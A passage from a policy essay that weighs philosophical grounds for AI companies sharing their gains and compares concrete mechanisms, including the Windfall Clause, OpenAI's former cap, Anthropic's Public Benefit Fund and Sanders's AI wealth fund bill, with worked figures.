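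The translator has a better reply to Mill if her published translations helped train the model that replaced her, since Mill's losing candidates had not given the winner his skills. Kandpal and Raffel mention critics who call AI training exploitative because the models can outcompete the people whose work went into them. The translator's reply draws on the argument about contribution, and it covers only some of those who lose their jobs. Illustrators and programmers can use it, but a warehouse worker who loses her job to a robot probably can't.

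Another case for compensation does not accuse the developer of doing anything wrong. A government may allow a disruptive technology because people will be better off overall, and it seems unfair if a minority then bears most of the losses. On this view, though, everyone who gains ought to pay, including customers who get cheaper translations, and the way to collect from them is taxation. Furendal adds that the technology may also damage the tax system. Welfare states depend heavily on taxing wages, and neither a machine nor an unemployed worker pays income tax. Governments could then have more people to support and less money to support them, which is a reason to tax profits or capital more, whether or not anybody was wronged.

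### Luck and market position

Economists define rent as income beyond the minimum needed to get someone to do the work or supply the resource. A singer who would perform for as little as $1,000 but receives $50,000 earns $49,000 in rent. She would still perform if the government taxed some of that rent, which makes rent attractive to tax. Many people also think recipients have a weaker claim to rent than to the rest of their income. According to Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026), one purpose of Sanders's plan is to stop AI companies from making windfall gains on content they did not produce.

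Some developers' profits would probably be rent. Furendal thinks that it will never again be as cheap or easy to extract the value of human writing. The early developers collected that writing before websites began to charge, and before AI-written text became so common that newcomers have trouble filtering it out. Luck also matters in research. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention penicillin, which was discovered thanks to a stray Petri dish, and add that even well-organised scientists can't know in advance which line of work will succeed. But the developers may not end up with the rent. Furendal suspects that the best AI engineers earn a good deal of it, because so few people can do their jobs, and in that case a levy on developers' profits would miss that share.

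It is hard to tell rent from a reward for taking risks. Suppose that investors put $10 billion into each of ten laboratories, that nine fail, and that the tenth ends up worth $150 billion. The investors as a group spent $100 billion, and they would not have done so without hope of getting at least that much back, so at most $50 billion of the winner's $140 billion gain can be rent. If a government took the whole gain, investors would not fund the next ten laboratories.

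Nozick would object even if someone could measure the rent exactly. He thought people can be entitled to things they did nothing to deserve, such as their own kidneys. And if the developer has no special claim to the money because it came from luck, neither does anyone else. This seems to me a good reply to anyone who says the rent already belongs to the public, but the case for sharing it doesn't depend on that claim. The size of the profits depends on copyright, patent and competition laws, which the public is free to change. It is fairest to change them, or to get developers to commit to sharing, before anyone knows who will win, because investors can then take this into account. Greene supported the Asilomar principle for a similar reason.

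### Resources that belong to everyone

John Locke argued in the 17th century that people can make unowned things their own by working on them, provided that they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Philosophers call this condition the Lockean proviso, and the more strictly it is read, the more a developer owes under it.

Nozick read Locke's proviso loosely, as allowing someone to take something if nobody ends up worse off than if it had stayed unowned. He gave the example of a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available materials and sells it only on his own terms. Nozick held that the researcher wrongs no one, because other people can still get the same materials. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe a similar real case. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented the obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations,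 while mothers and babies whom the forceps could have saved died. Under Nozick's test, this would not be unjust, which many people will take as a reason to reject the test.

Developers pass the same test easily, since a company that copies the web leaves it there for everyone else. Furendal imagines a sceptic who compares data to a river, where a company that builds a power station owns the electricity but leaves the water for others to use. He answers that the river may be drying up. If AI systems take readers away from news sites, the sites can't pay journalists, and people will add less writing of good quality to the web. Williams makes a similar complaint about the flood of low-quality AI text that volunteers and reviewers have to sort through. Such damage could breach even Nozick's proviso, but the developer would owe only enough to leave people no worse off overall, and someone who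 finds AI useful may already be better off.

Left-libertarians, such as Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne, agree with Nozick that people own themselves but hold that natural resources belong to everyone in common, so anyone who takes more than a fair share must compensate everyone else. Thomas Paine made a similar argument in *Agrarian Justice* (1797), which proposed that landowners fund a grant to everyone who reached the age of 21. On this view, an AI developer would owe money for the land, minerals and energy it uses, but these may account for only a small part of the company's value. Furendal extends Paine's reasoning to data, but the extension is shaky, because Paine claimed only the value of the uncultivated earth for the public and left the value of improvements to whoever made them. People wrote the text on the web, so all of its value comes from improvement, and a public claim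 to it has to rest on what people contributed rather than on common ownership.

Catholic teaching gives everyone a broader claim. It accepts private property but holds that God meant the earth's goods for the whole human family, so owners have obligations to people who lack such goods. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* applies this to AI and says that data should be managed "as a common or shared good". Matthew Gaudet, a technology ethicist, quotes the encyclical in the Catholic magazine America and concludes that AI companies should give American public libraries free use of their full-featured products, as fair compensation and not as charity. Subscribers pay between $20 and $200 a month for these products.

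A reader who doesn't share the theology can reach a similar conclusion through *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025), which points out that copyrights and patents expire because knowledge ultimately belongs to the public. But when a novel's copyright expires, the public gets back the novel but not everything that people make from it, and publishers may still charge for new editions. Both arguments support access to AI more clearly than a share of the profits.

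### Great wealth

A duty of beneficence applies wherever a developer's money came from. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that if you can save a child from drowning in a shallow pond, you ought to do it even if it ruins your clothes, and that rich people are in the same position towards the very poor. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use a mild version of this idea, that if a developer can do something extraordinarily good for humanity with little sacrifice, it would be wrong not to. Volvo did something like this in 1959, when it let other manufacturers use its new three-point seat belt without paying royalties. The design has since saved somewhere between 250,000 and 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

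An AI developer might answer that its costs are large. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost should be judged against the good it would do, and that even a very large sum is minor compared with the possible gains for the whole world. But if a cost counts as small whenever the benefit is much larger, almost any sacrifice becomes a duty, and the mild principle turns into the demanding one they were trying to avoid. It makes more sense to compare the cost with what the giver would have left. A founder with $20 billion could give away half without noticing a difference in how she lives. A company that still loses money has less to spare, so the founders and early investors currently owe more under beneficence than the developer itself does.

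No specific recipient can demand money owed under a duty of beneficence, so a developer that relies on this ground alone keeps control of the whole programme.

### Whether the debt is already paid

Nozick had a general answer to anyone who claims a share of a rich person's gains. He imagined a million basketball fans each willingly paying 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain play. Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, and Nozick thought no one could justly complain, since the fans were entitled to spend their money as they liked. An AI developer can argue that its subscribers were equally entitled to spend their money on its product. It can add that it pays its staff and suppliers what they agreed to and pays its taxes like everyone else.

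This answer depends on every earlier exchange having been voluntary. Nozick required people to put right any injustice in how they acquired their property, so even he would want a developer to pay for pirated books. Contributors to Stack Overflow agreed to its terms, but they could not have known what they were agreeing to. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also doubt that wages and taxes have fairly repaid everyone whose work AI depends on, such as miners of rare minerals in distant countries. A follower of Nozick would say that a wage is fair if the miner accepted it. Anyone who thinks that desperate people accept unfair wages will disagree, and facts about AI cannot settle this disagreement.

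Taxes could meet much of a developer's obligation if they were high enough and the revenue reached the right people. A developer that relies on this argument can't consistently lobby for lower taxes. Even high taxes would do little for contributors and displaced workers abroad.

Another reply is that most of the benefit reaches users without anyone having to share it. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus studied American business from 1948 to 2001 and concluded that producers captured only a minuscule part of what society gained from new technology. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* gives his estimate as about 2.2%. At that rate, for every dollar innovators kept, other people gained about $44, mostly as customers who got better or cheaper products.

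If AI follows the same pattern, arguments over who gets the profits concern a small part of the value it creates. But the 2.2% share that innovators kept is an average over half a century of innovations, and it is so low partly because they lost their advantages over time. Anthropic's valuation of $2.01 trillion makes sense only if investors expect either that its products will create around $90 trillion of value at that share, or that the company will keep a far larger share than innovators usually have.

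The gains to users are also unevenly spread. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) argues that AI already benefits most Americans, citing better detection of breast cancer and an 11% rise in the average balance of a common type of retirement account. That rise doesn't help people without such an account, and its link to AI is loose. Cheap translation doesn't make up for a translator's lost salary. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also note that two billion people have no internet access. Nordhaus's finding is a good reason not to treat a developer's profits as the main measure of what it owes humanity, but it doesn't address the claims of people who have lost more than they gained.

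### A fund for one country's citizens

The table shows which commitment each argument would justify if it succeeds.

| Ground | Who has the claim | What sets the amount | Commitment it would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of work | Identifiable creators, and everyone who shares in the digital commons | How much the product depends on their work, which nobody can measure well | Licence fees for creators and a broad dividend for everyone else |
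| Publicly funded research | The public and the scientific community | What it takes to keep research going | Open publication where safe, and money for science and education |
| Compensation for lost jobs | Displaced workers, wherever they live | Their losses | Income support and retraining |
| Unearned gain | No one in particular, so the public decides | Profit beyond what was needed to attract the investment | A windfall clause, which is an advance promise to give away a rising share of extremely large profits |
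| Common resources, as Nozick reads the proviso | Anyone left worse off | The net damage | Repair of harm to the digital commons, if there is any |
| Common resources, for left-libertarians | Everyone in the world | The value of the natural resources used | A global dividend, probably modest |
| Common resources, in Catholic teaching | Everyone, above all those in need | What people need to share in the good | Free or cheap access |
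| Beneficence | No one in particular | What the giver can easily spare | Donations to wherever they do most good |

In June 2026 Sanders introduced a bill that would put half the stock of the biggest AI companies into a fund for the American people. He points out that OpenAI has proposed a national fund that would give "every citizen" a stake in AI-driven growth, and that Anthropic has suggested national funds with stakes in AI.

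Sanders's main argument does not fit his fund well, because it appeals to the collective knowledge of humanity but the fund pays Americans. American writers and programmers supplied a lot of the training data, so the argument supports paying Americans something, but a Kenyan who edits Wikipedia has as good a claim as an American who does. Publicly funded research justifies the fund a little better, because American taxpayers paid for a great deal of it. But Canadian public money supported Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks, the technique behind today's models.

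The need to compensate people for lost jobs doesn't justify equal payments to all citizens. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, discusses the fund as a possible response to the risk of job losses. But an equal dividend gives a surgeon whose job is safe as much as it gives a translator who has lost hers, and it gives a translator in Portugal nothing. To compensate for lost jobs, the fund would have to pay displaced workers first, and even then it would reach only the American ones.

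The argument from unearned gain is the best one for the fund. American law protects these companies' property and sets the terms on which they compete, so American voters have a reasonable claim to decide what happens to profits that weren't needed to motivate anyone's work or investment. This argument would justify a tax on exceptional profits more readily than taking half of every large company's stock, since the stock's value also reflects the ordinary return on investors' money.

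Sanders compares his fund with the oil funds of Norway and Alaska. The comparison doesn't work because Norway and Alaska sold oil from their own territory, whereas Sanders describes the resource behind AI as the knowledge, creativity and labour of mankind. Left-libertarians would object even to the oil funds, because they think natural resources belong to everyone, and Catholic teaching doesn't limit what is owed by nationality either.

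Beneficence gives the fund the least support, because a few thousand dollars would do more good for people much poorer than the average American household. About one person in ten worldwide lives on less than $3 a day, and very few of them would qualify.

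## Setting how much to share and in what form

The arguments for sharing benefits don't specify an amount, so a developer making a commitment has to choose what to measure (profits, revenue or the company's value), what fraction of it to give away, and when to start paying. The measure matters a great deal now, because a frontier developer can be worth more than a trillion dollars and still have no profit to share.

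### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out how an AI company could promise to give away a rising share of extremely large profits. These are annual profits of about 1% or more of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The paper measures profits against the world economy because AI might make the economy grow so much that a sum that looks like a windfall now would later look modest.

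Their illustrative schedule works like an income tax, with each rate applying only to the profits inside its band. The dollar figures below assume world output of roughly $120 trillion a year.

| Annual profits as a share of world output | In today's dollars, roughly | Rate on profits within the band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
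| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Over 10% | Over $12 trillion | 50% |

In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. In total it owes about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits. Each rate applies only to the profits within its band, so the company always keeps more by earning more. The 1% band raises little money, but it gives the company practice in paying and makes it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

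When the clause was proposed, Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, was the only company with estimated profits high enough to owe anything. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers use, made about $84 billion before tax in the year to January 2025, so it would have owed nothing. If a chip maker earned $250 billion today, it would owe 1% of the $130 billion above the $120 billion threshold, which is $1.3 billion, or about half a percent of its profits. A clause that only AI developers signed might not cover chip makers, even though they receive much of what developers spend.

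Anthropic would owe nothing under the same schedule. It made an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025 and another of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. O'Keefe and colleagues define profits as income before tax, and on that measure Anthropic lost about $80.7 billion in those six months. Most of this loss came from a rise in the company's own valuation. Anthropic had raised money with notes that convert into shares, the blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. When its valuation rose, the notes became more valuable, and accounting rules treat that as a cost to the company. The rise therefore made investors richer while moving Anthropic further from the profits at which it would owe anything.

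A better definition of profit would fix that problem, but it would not make Anthropic pay. The company made an operating profit in the quarter to June. In the next quarter, its adjusted operating profit was about $1.8 billion, or 11% of its $16.8 billion revenue, and it would have to earn roughly 16 times as much to reach even the 1% band. To reach the 20% band, it would have to earn $1.2 trillion a year, which is close to the roughly $1.5 trillion at which investors buying its shares in November 2026 valued the whole company.

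O'Keefe and colleagues say they designed the clause for a narrow set of unlikely futures, and they accept that AI could put people out of work without any company earning a windfall. A director who wants to help those people needs a different commitment.

### Whether companies would sign

O'Keefe and colleagues think a company could have selfish reasons to sign a promise to share its profits. Customers might prefer a company that had signed, and so might the scarce researchers it wants to hire. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one, though firms with good and bad reputations probably differ in other ways that affect pay. A government might also be slower to tax or seize a company that had signed, and foreign governments that expected a share would object if the home government nationalised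 it.

They also argue that signing costs very little. An earlier version of the proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), estimates the cost by assuming that a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning enough by 2060 to owe $488 billion a year forever. At a discount rate of roughly 10% a year, the promise costs the company about $650 million in present value. That is about 60% more than America's largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

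The low cost also matters legally. Directors of an American company must act in its interests, so a court might object to a donation of hundreds of billions of dollars. But courts judge a decision by what the directors could expect when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. He eventually made more than $5.3 billion from them, although investors had valued the whole company at $100 million earlier that year. The options were still a reasonable form of pay, because nobody could have counted on that result.

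This argument gets weaker as the windfall gets more likely. If an investor in 2026 thinks a leading developer has a 10% chance of owing the same $488 billion a year from 2040, the promise now costs well over $100 billion at the same discount rate. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more legal freedom to accept such a cost, but it is no longer small. The best time to sign was before anyone could see who would win, as Joshua Greene said of the Asilomar principle.

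The political benefits to the company are also a reason for the public to be careful. At a profit of $1 trillion, a signatory would donate $8.8 billion under the illustrative schedule. If the goodwill from signing persuaded a government to set the company's tax rate one percentage point lower, the company would save $10 billion, and the public would be worse off than without the clause.

The clause could also make the race to build AI less dangerous. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Paolo Bova, Jonas Emanuel Müller and Benjamin Harack added a windfall clause to a game-theory model in which firms compete to build extremely powerful AI and feel pressure to deploy it before it is safe. A firm that has agreed to give away much of what it would win has less to gain from neglecting safety to win, and its competitors benefit when it takes more care. In the model, firms gained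 from joining in a wide range of cases, and they joined more often when the competition was more dangerous. They also rarely wanted to leave after learning how capable their competitors were.

These results come from a model of firms, and they depend on the clause taking a substantial part of the prize. A company that gives away less than 1% of a trillion-dollar profit has almost as much reason to race as before. The clause would therefore need much higher rates to be useful for safety than companies would easily agree to.

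### OpenAI's cap and the stake that replaced it

OpenAI used to have an arrangement that would have taken much more of any extreme profits. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns, and anything above the cap was to go to the non-profit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues mention this model as a possible variant of their clause because it directly limits how rich a few lucky shareholders can become.

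OpenAI dropped the cap when it reorganised in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

Whether this was a good exchange for the public depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors had put in $50 billion under caps that averaged 20 times their money. They would have been entitled to the first $1 trillion of payouts, and the non-profit to everything after that. If total payouts stay below about $1.35 trillion, a 26% stake brings in more than the cap would have. At $5 trillion, the non-profit would have received $4 trillion under the cap, but gets $1.3 trillion from the stake, plus whatever the warrant adds. In return for a share of more ordinary success, the non-profit gave up most of the proceeds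 of a windfall, which is the case the cap was designed for.

The OpenAI Foundation has also given away very little of what it owns. It has committed $25 billion to health and to protection against the risks of AI, about 15% of its roughly $167 billion in holdings. In 2025 it granted about $41 million, or two and a half cents for every $100 it held. At that rate it would take about 600 years to spend the $25 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, because the foundation acquired its stake only two months before the end of the year and can't easily sell shares in a private company. But OpenAI gave no timetable when it announced the $25 billion, so nobody can say that the foundation is behind schedule. American law generally makes private foundations pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. If the foundation did the same, it would give more than $8 billion a year.

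### Anthropic's fund

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund starts with 5% of the company's shares and could receive another 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. It resembles another variant that O'Keefe and colleagues considered, in which a company hands over shares when its value passes a certain level. Anthropic wrote in its announcement, as quoted by The National, that "the more Anthropic grows, the larger the share of the company" that can serve the public.

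Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that Anthropic's filing for its share sale shows 846.8 million shares as already contributed to the fund. The fund needed the stockholders' approval, which they had presumably given by then, although she doesn't mention a vote. The contributed shares were 5% of the company as of 30 June. Anthropic has since sold new shares to the public, and its $1.5 trillion valuation at the sale price of $83 implies about 18 billion shares in total, so the fund's holding is now closer to 4.7%.

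A lot of money depends on the choice of baseline. According to TechCrunch, whose reporting Canelakes cites, the baseline is the $83 at which Anthropic sold its shares, so the price would have to reach about $124.50 before the board could add the first 2%. A funding round in May 2026 had valued the company at $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). If Anthropic had used that valuation as its baseline, the rise to $1.5 trillion would already have passed the first 50% step, and the extra 2% would be worth about $30 billion. Some of that rise was new money from investors, though, which a careful formula would leave out.

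The size of the fund after a boom depends on an ambiguity in the formula. If each step builds on the one before, the price has to rise by half, then by half again, and so on. A tenfold rise, to $830, contains five such steps, so the fund would own 15% of the company. If Anthropic instead counts every step from the baseline, each one is worth $41.50, a tenfold rise contains 18 of them, and the fund would own 41%. With the company worth $15 trillion, the difference would be $3.9 trillion. (These totals simply add the percentages. If Anthropic issued new shares at each step, they would dilute the fund's earlier holding, and the totals would be about 14% and 34%.)

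Anthropic has said it will disclose more about these milestones, but its published wording fits both readings. The compounding one seems more likely. If Anthropic counted from the baseline and added the percentages, the fund would own nearly all of the company once the company's value had grown 25-fold, and investors would be unlikely to have bought shares on those terms. The first step comes at $124.50 under either reading. The difference would first matter at $166, so Anthropic should settle the ambiguity well before then.

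Even the 15% is only a possibility, since the board has discretion over every addition. The steps also give the board a reason to hesitate. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that when obligations jump at a particular point, a company has a motive to stay just below it. At $124.50 a share, 2% of Anthropic would be worth about $45 billion, and the other shareholders would be slightly better off if the price stopped a few cents short. This is a small flaw, because they would not want to hold the price down for long to avoid a 2% loss, but a formula that added a little stock for each dollar of growth wouldn't have it.

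Roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares would serve public purposes once other pledges are included, according to a Reuters report that KSL.com published. The company cannot promise much of that, because it belongs to its co-founders and employees. The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the sale price. Anthropic calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its filing, according to Canelakes. Employees have pledged about $23 billion more. The company will match their donations with up to three shares for each one donated, at a cost of roughly $53 billion if the shares are worth $95. The fund and the matching shares together make up just under 8% of Anthropic, which is the fairer figure for what the company itself is giving up.

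Almost none of this has reached anyone yet. Anthropic has not announced a timetable for the fund's payments, and because it wholly owns the fund, outsiders gain nothing until the fund gives something away. Earlier in November, the company separately pledged $50 million to charities in the San Francisco area, and four local organisations shared the first $500,000.

The fund would also look much smaller if Anthropic followed Elon Musk's advice and gave the shares directly to the public. At the 23 November price of $87.64, the shares were worth about $74 billion, which is about $220 for each person in the United States or about $9 for each person in the world.

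### Public funds that hold AI stock

Bernie Sanders's bill would transfer much more, half the stock of the largest AI companies. Based on the figures given for the plan, a fund of about $7 trillion would pay out 5% of its value a year, or $350 billion. That is a little over $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million residents, or about $4,000 for a family of four.

The source of the cash is less clear. Anthropic's revenue over the 12 months to September 2026 was $35 billion, and it spent most of that on running the business. Its stock is valuable because investors expect large profits later, and half of those future profits can't be paid out to people now. Unless the companies started paying large dividends, the fund would have to raise most of the $350 billion each year by selling stock. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares every year, half of its original holding would be gone in about 14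 years.

That might not matter if the remaining shares rose in value by more than 5% a year. But the fund would sell enough shares each year that it could push prices down. Anthropic's sale, the largest ever, raised about $93.5 billion, and the fund would have to sell nearly four times as much every year. A smaller dividend that rose with the companies' actual profits would be easier to keep up, though it would start close to zero.

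OpenAI's own proposal for a national fund avoids these difficulties by giving no numbers and leaving governments and companies to work out how to fill the fund. The proposal therefore commits OpenAI to nothing, since a fund holding half the company's stock would be as consistent with it as one holding a thousandth.

### Older rules for genes and the seabed

Other industries faced the question of how much to share before AI developers did. In 2000, the ethics committee of the Human Genome Organisation, an international body of genetics researchers, recommended that companies profiting from human genetic research devote 1–3% of their annual net profit to healthcare infrastructure or humanitarian work. Its reasoning resembles the argument from common resources, since all humans share nearly all of their genome and nobody in particular produced it.

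For most companies, these percentages would require larger contributions than the Windfall Clause, though they look small next to half a company. A chip maker with an annual profit of $250 billion would give between $2.5 billion and $7.5 billion under the genetics rule, compared with $1.3 billion under the clause. The clause would require more than the committee's lowest rate only once annual profits reached about $1.2 trillion.

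Countries accepted a similar obligation in the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under Article 82, a country that extracts oil or minerals from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from the coast must share some of the proceeds with other countries. It pays nothing for the first five years of production at a site. In the sixth year it pays 1% of the value or volume of the site's output, and the rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7% in the twelfth year. Developing countries that are net importers of the mineral they extract are exempt.

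Payments under Article 82 are based on production, not profit, so a country owes them even if the site loses money. It pays nothing for the first five years of production, which lets it recover some of its costs. If Anthropic followed the same rule, with 2023 (when it had revenue of $41 million) as its first year of production, it would start paying in 2028. At its current revenue, it would owe $350 million that year and $2.45 billion a year from 2034.

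The table applies each rule to the same imaginary developer at two stages. At first it resembles Anthropic in late 2026 and is worth $1.5 trillion, with revenue of $35 billion and no profit. Later it is worth $15 trillion, with revenue of $2.5 trillion and a profit of $1 trillion.

| Rule | At $1.5 trillion, with no profit | At $15 trillion, with $1 trillion of profit |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause, illustrative rates | Nothing | $8.8 billion a year |
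| Human Genome Organisation | Nothing | $10 billion to $30 billion a year |
| Law of the Sea, at the full 7% | $2.45 billion a year | $175 billion a year |
| OpenAI's old cap | Nothing | Nothing until investors reach their caps, then everything |
| Anthropic's fund | Stock worth about $75 billion | A claim on $150 billion of the year's profit, or $410 billion if steps count from the baseline |
| A stake like the OpenAI Foundation's | Stock worth $390 billion | A claim on $260 billion of the year's profit, before any warrant |
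| Sanders's bill | Stock worth $750 billion | A claim on $500 billion of the year's profit |
| OpenAI's proposed national fund | Unspecified | Unspecified |

Shareholders' claims are less certain than the yearly payments. They apply to what remains after tax, which the company may reinvest for years. The Anthropic row is also based on the board granting every addition it can. Still, the clause written specifically for enormous AI profits is the least demanding rule with a stated rate, even when the developer makes a trillion dollars a year.

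### Profits, shares, taxes and free access

A company with a commitment based on profits pays only when it can afford to, but a growing company can put off making a profit for a long time. Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that thezvi quotes. Such spending may be sensible, but it delays the sharing of profits. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a signatory could also make unnecessary investments to keep its profits low. Revenue arrives earlier and is harder to hide, but a levy on it burdens companies with thin margins, and a developer may pass the cost on to customers.

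Shares suit a company with a high value and little cash. A developer can transfer them before it makes a profit, and their price already reflects what investors expect the company to earn. O'Keefe and colleagues add that a company can't easily push down its own market value to avoid an obligation, because its shareholders would object. But a charity can't plan around a gift whose value changes by the hour. In its first three days of trading, Anthropic's share price fell from $111.50 to $87.64, which took about $20 billion off the value of the fund. A public fund that holds AI stock also does better when AI companies earn more, so its beneficiaries might come to oppose a safety measure that would lower the share price.

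The great advantage of taxation over voluntary promises is that it also applies to companies that promised nothing. A company that promises more than its competitors puts itself at a disadvantage, which a tax avoids by treating them all the same way. An elected legislature can also change the tax rate when circumstances change. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall. They defend the Windfall Clause because it needs only a few companies to agree, rather than a political majority, and because the money can cross borders, which tax revenue mostly doesn't.

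Free access gives people the product itself. It can reach someone who will never own a share, and it would suit those who think that data or knowledge belongs to everyone, but it does little for a translator who has lost her salary. Its value is also easy to overstate. If a developer gives 100 million people a subscription that normally costs $20 a month, it can claim to be giving away $24 billion a year. Most of those people might never have subscribed, and the real cost is the extra computing plus the revenue lost from those who would have. A promise of access should specify how many people will get which model, with what limits on use, and for how long. Otherwise the developer could keep its promise with an old model that it no longer sells.

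These forms can be combined to make up for each other's weaknesses. A developer could give a fixed block of shares now, pay a small percentage of its revenue after a few exempt years, and accept a much higher rate on profits if they ever become as enormous as its investors hope. The shares and the revenue payments would bring in money while people are losing their jobs.

Such a package could also allow for a later tax. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a clause could release the company from its donations if its donations and taxes together exceeded a reasonable limit. If the clause went further and let the company subtract any new tax on its windfall from its promised donations, the tax would cost the company nothing extra until it exceeded the promised amount. Until then, the company would have little financial reason to lobby against the tax.

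## Deciding who should receive the benefits

The day after Anthropic announced its fund, Elon Musk promised to give one share in SpaceX, his rocket and AI company, to "every kid in America". The shares would be worth nearly $11 billion, or about $148 for each of 73 million children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026). Each child would get the same amount regardless of family wealth, and children in other countries would get nothing. Musk's promise specifies who benefits, but AI companies have mostly not settled who will choose the recipients, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

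Musk's rule gives an equal share to everyone who meets its age and country limits. Equal shares are cheap to administer and hard to manipulate, because nobody has to prove need, loss or merit. They also fit the view that AI draws on an inheritance that belongs to everyone. But they give no more to people who have nothing than to people who are already well off.

The "priority view", named by the philosopher Derek Parfit, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Unlike a belief in equality, it gives no reason to make the rich poorer when nobody gains. It also goes further than the observation that money does more for the poor. Economists often assume that each doubling of income is worth the same to anyone, which implies that $1,000 does about 35 times as much good for someone living on $1,000 a year as for someone living on $50,000. Under the priority view, the poorer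 person should come first even if both would gain equally in wellbeing.

Giving priority to the worst off often conflicts with paying the people AI has harmed or those whose work went into it. A laid-off American programmer is still richer than most people in the world, and so are many of the people who wrote the text on the web. If a developer owes the programmer for his code, it has to pay him even though a farmer in Malawi needs the money more. Giving priority to the worst off is most useful for distributing money that nobody in particular can claim, which probably includes most of a large voluntary fund.

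### Sharing after an enormous gain

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) tried to address who should receive the benefits without choosing a moral theory. They asked how the arrival of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive abilities, should change what people with different theories want. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a map that assigns a direction to every point. Someone who cares a lot about economic equality and someone who cares little about it start from different points, but new circumstances might give both a reason to move in the same direction.

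They propose three criteria for dividing the gains. The first, universal benefit, is that everyone alive during the transition to superintelligence should get some share, because everyone runs the risk that it goes wrong. Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but shares the risk. Compensation normally comes after the harm, but people who die can't receive it, so they suggest compensating people for the chance of harm. The girl's claim depends only on her exposure to the risk, not on being poor or having written anything that a developer used. This makes it a good argument for including everyone, but it offers little help in deciding how much each person should get.

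The second criterion is called "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. If the economy grows enormously, a very small part of it could satisfy many moral aims that people now reject only because of the cost. Bostrom and colleagues imagine guaranteeing everyone $40,000 a year. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, that would cost $304 trillion. This would be only 5% of world output if output reached about $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, depending on how one adjusts for local prices.

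That requires about six doublings. Over the past century, output per person doubled roughly every 35 years, so six doublings would take about two centuries at that pace. Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson, who has argued that after human-level AI the economy could double every year or even every month. Without such growth, the guarantee can't be justified on the grounds that it is cheap, because today it would cost about $330 trillion a year, nearly three times what the world produces.

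If the growth comes, giving a little instead of nothing will matter far more than giving a lot instead of a little. An extremely rich state that spent 0.1% of its income on foreign aid might be able to end poverty everywhere. A binding promise of a small share for everyone could then be worth more than a mission statement that promises everything but sets no minimum.

Continuity, the third criterion, is meant to limit two kinds of upheaval: wealth and power becoming concentrated in fewer hands, and wealth and power changing hands so thoroughly that a person's present position has little bearing on her future one. It appeals most to people who have something to lose. Bostrom and colleagues admit that if everyone swapped places at random, those who started out poor could expect to gain. They reply that people who want to help the poor for unselfish reasons want less inequality, not a few lucky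 poor people changing places with the rich. That is a fair reply, but continuity on its own gives no reason to reduce existing inequality.

Like Greene and the supporters of the Windfall Clause, they favour agreeing to share before anyone knows who will win, since most people would rather have a secure share than a small chance of a fortune. But the American government can now see that several leading developers are American, so it would give up much more by agreeing than it would have in 2018.

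All of this assumes, without argument, that superintelligence could arrive this century and make the world vastly richer. Even if it does, the criteria don't specify how large the shares should be, whether the worst off should get more, who should pay, or who should hand out the money. Bostrom and colleagues leave concrete proposals to later research. A guaranteed $40,000 would also still let one company own nearly everything else, so the floor has to come with some limit on concentrated power. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point when they say people should keep control over their own lives.

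### Global promises and national payments

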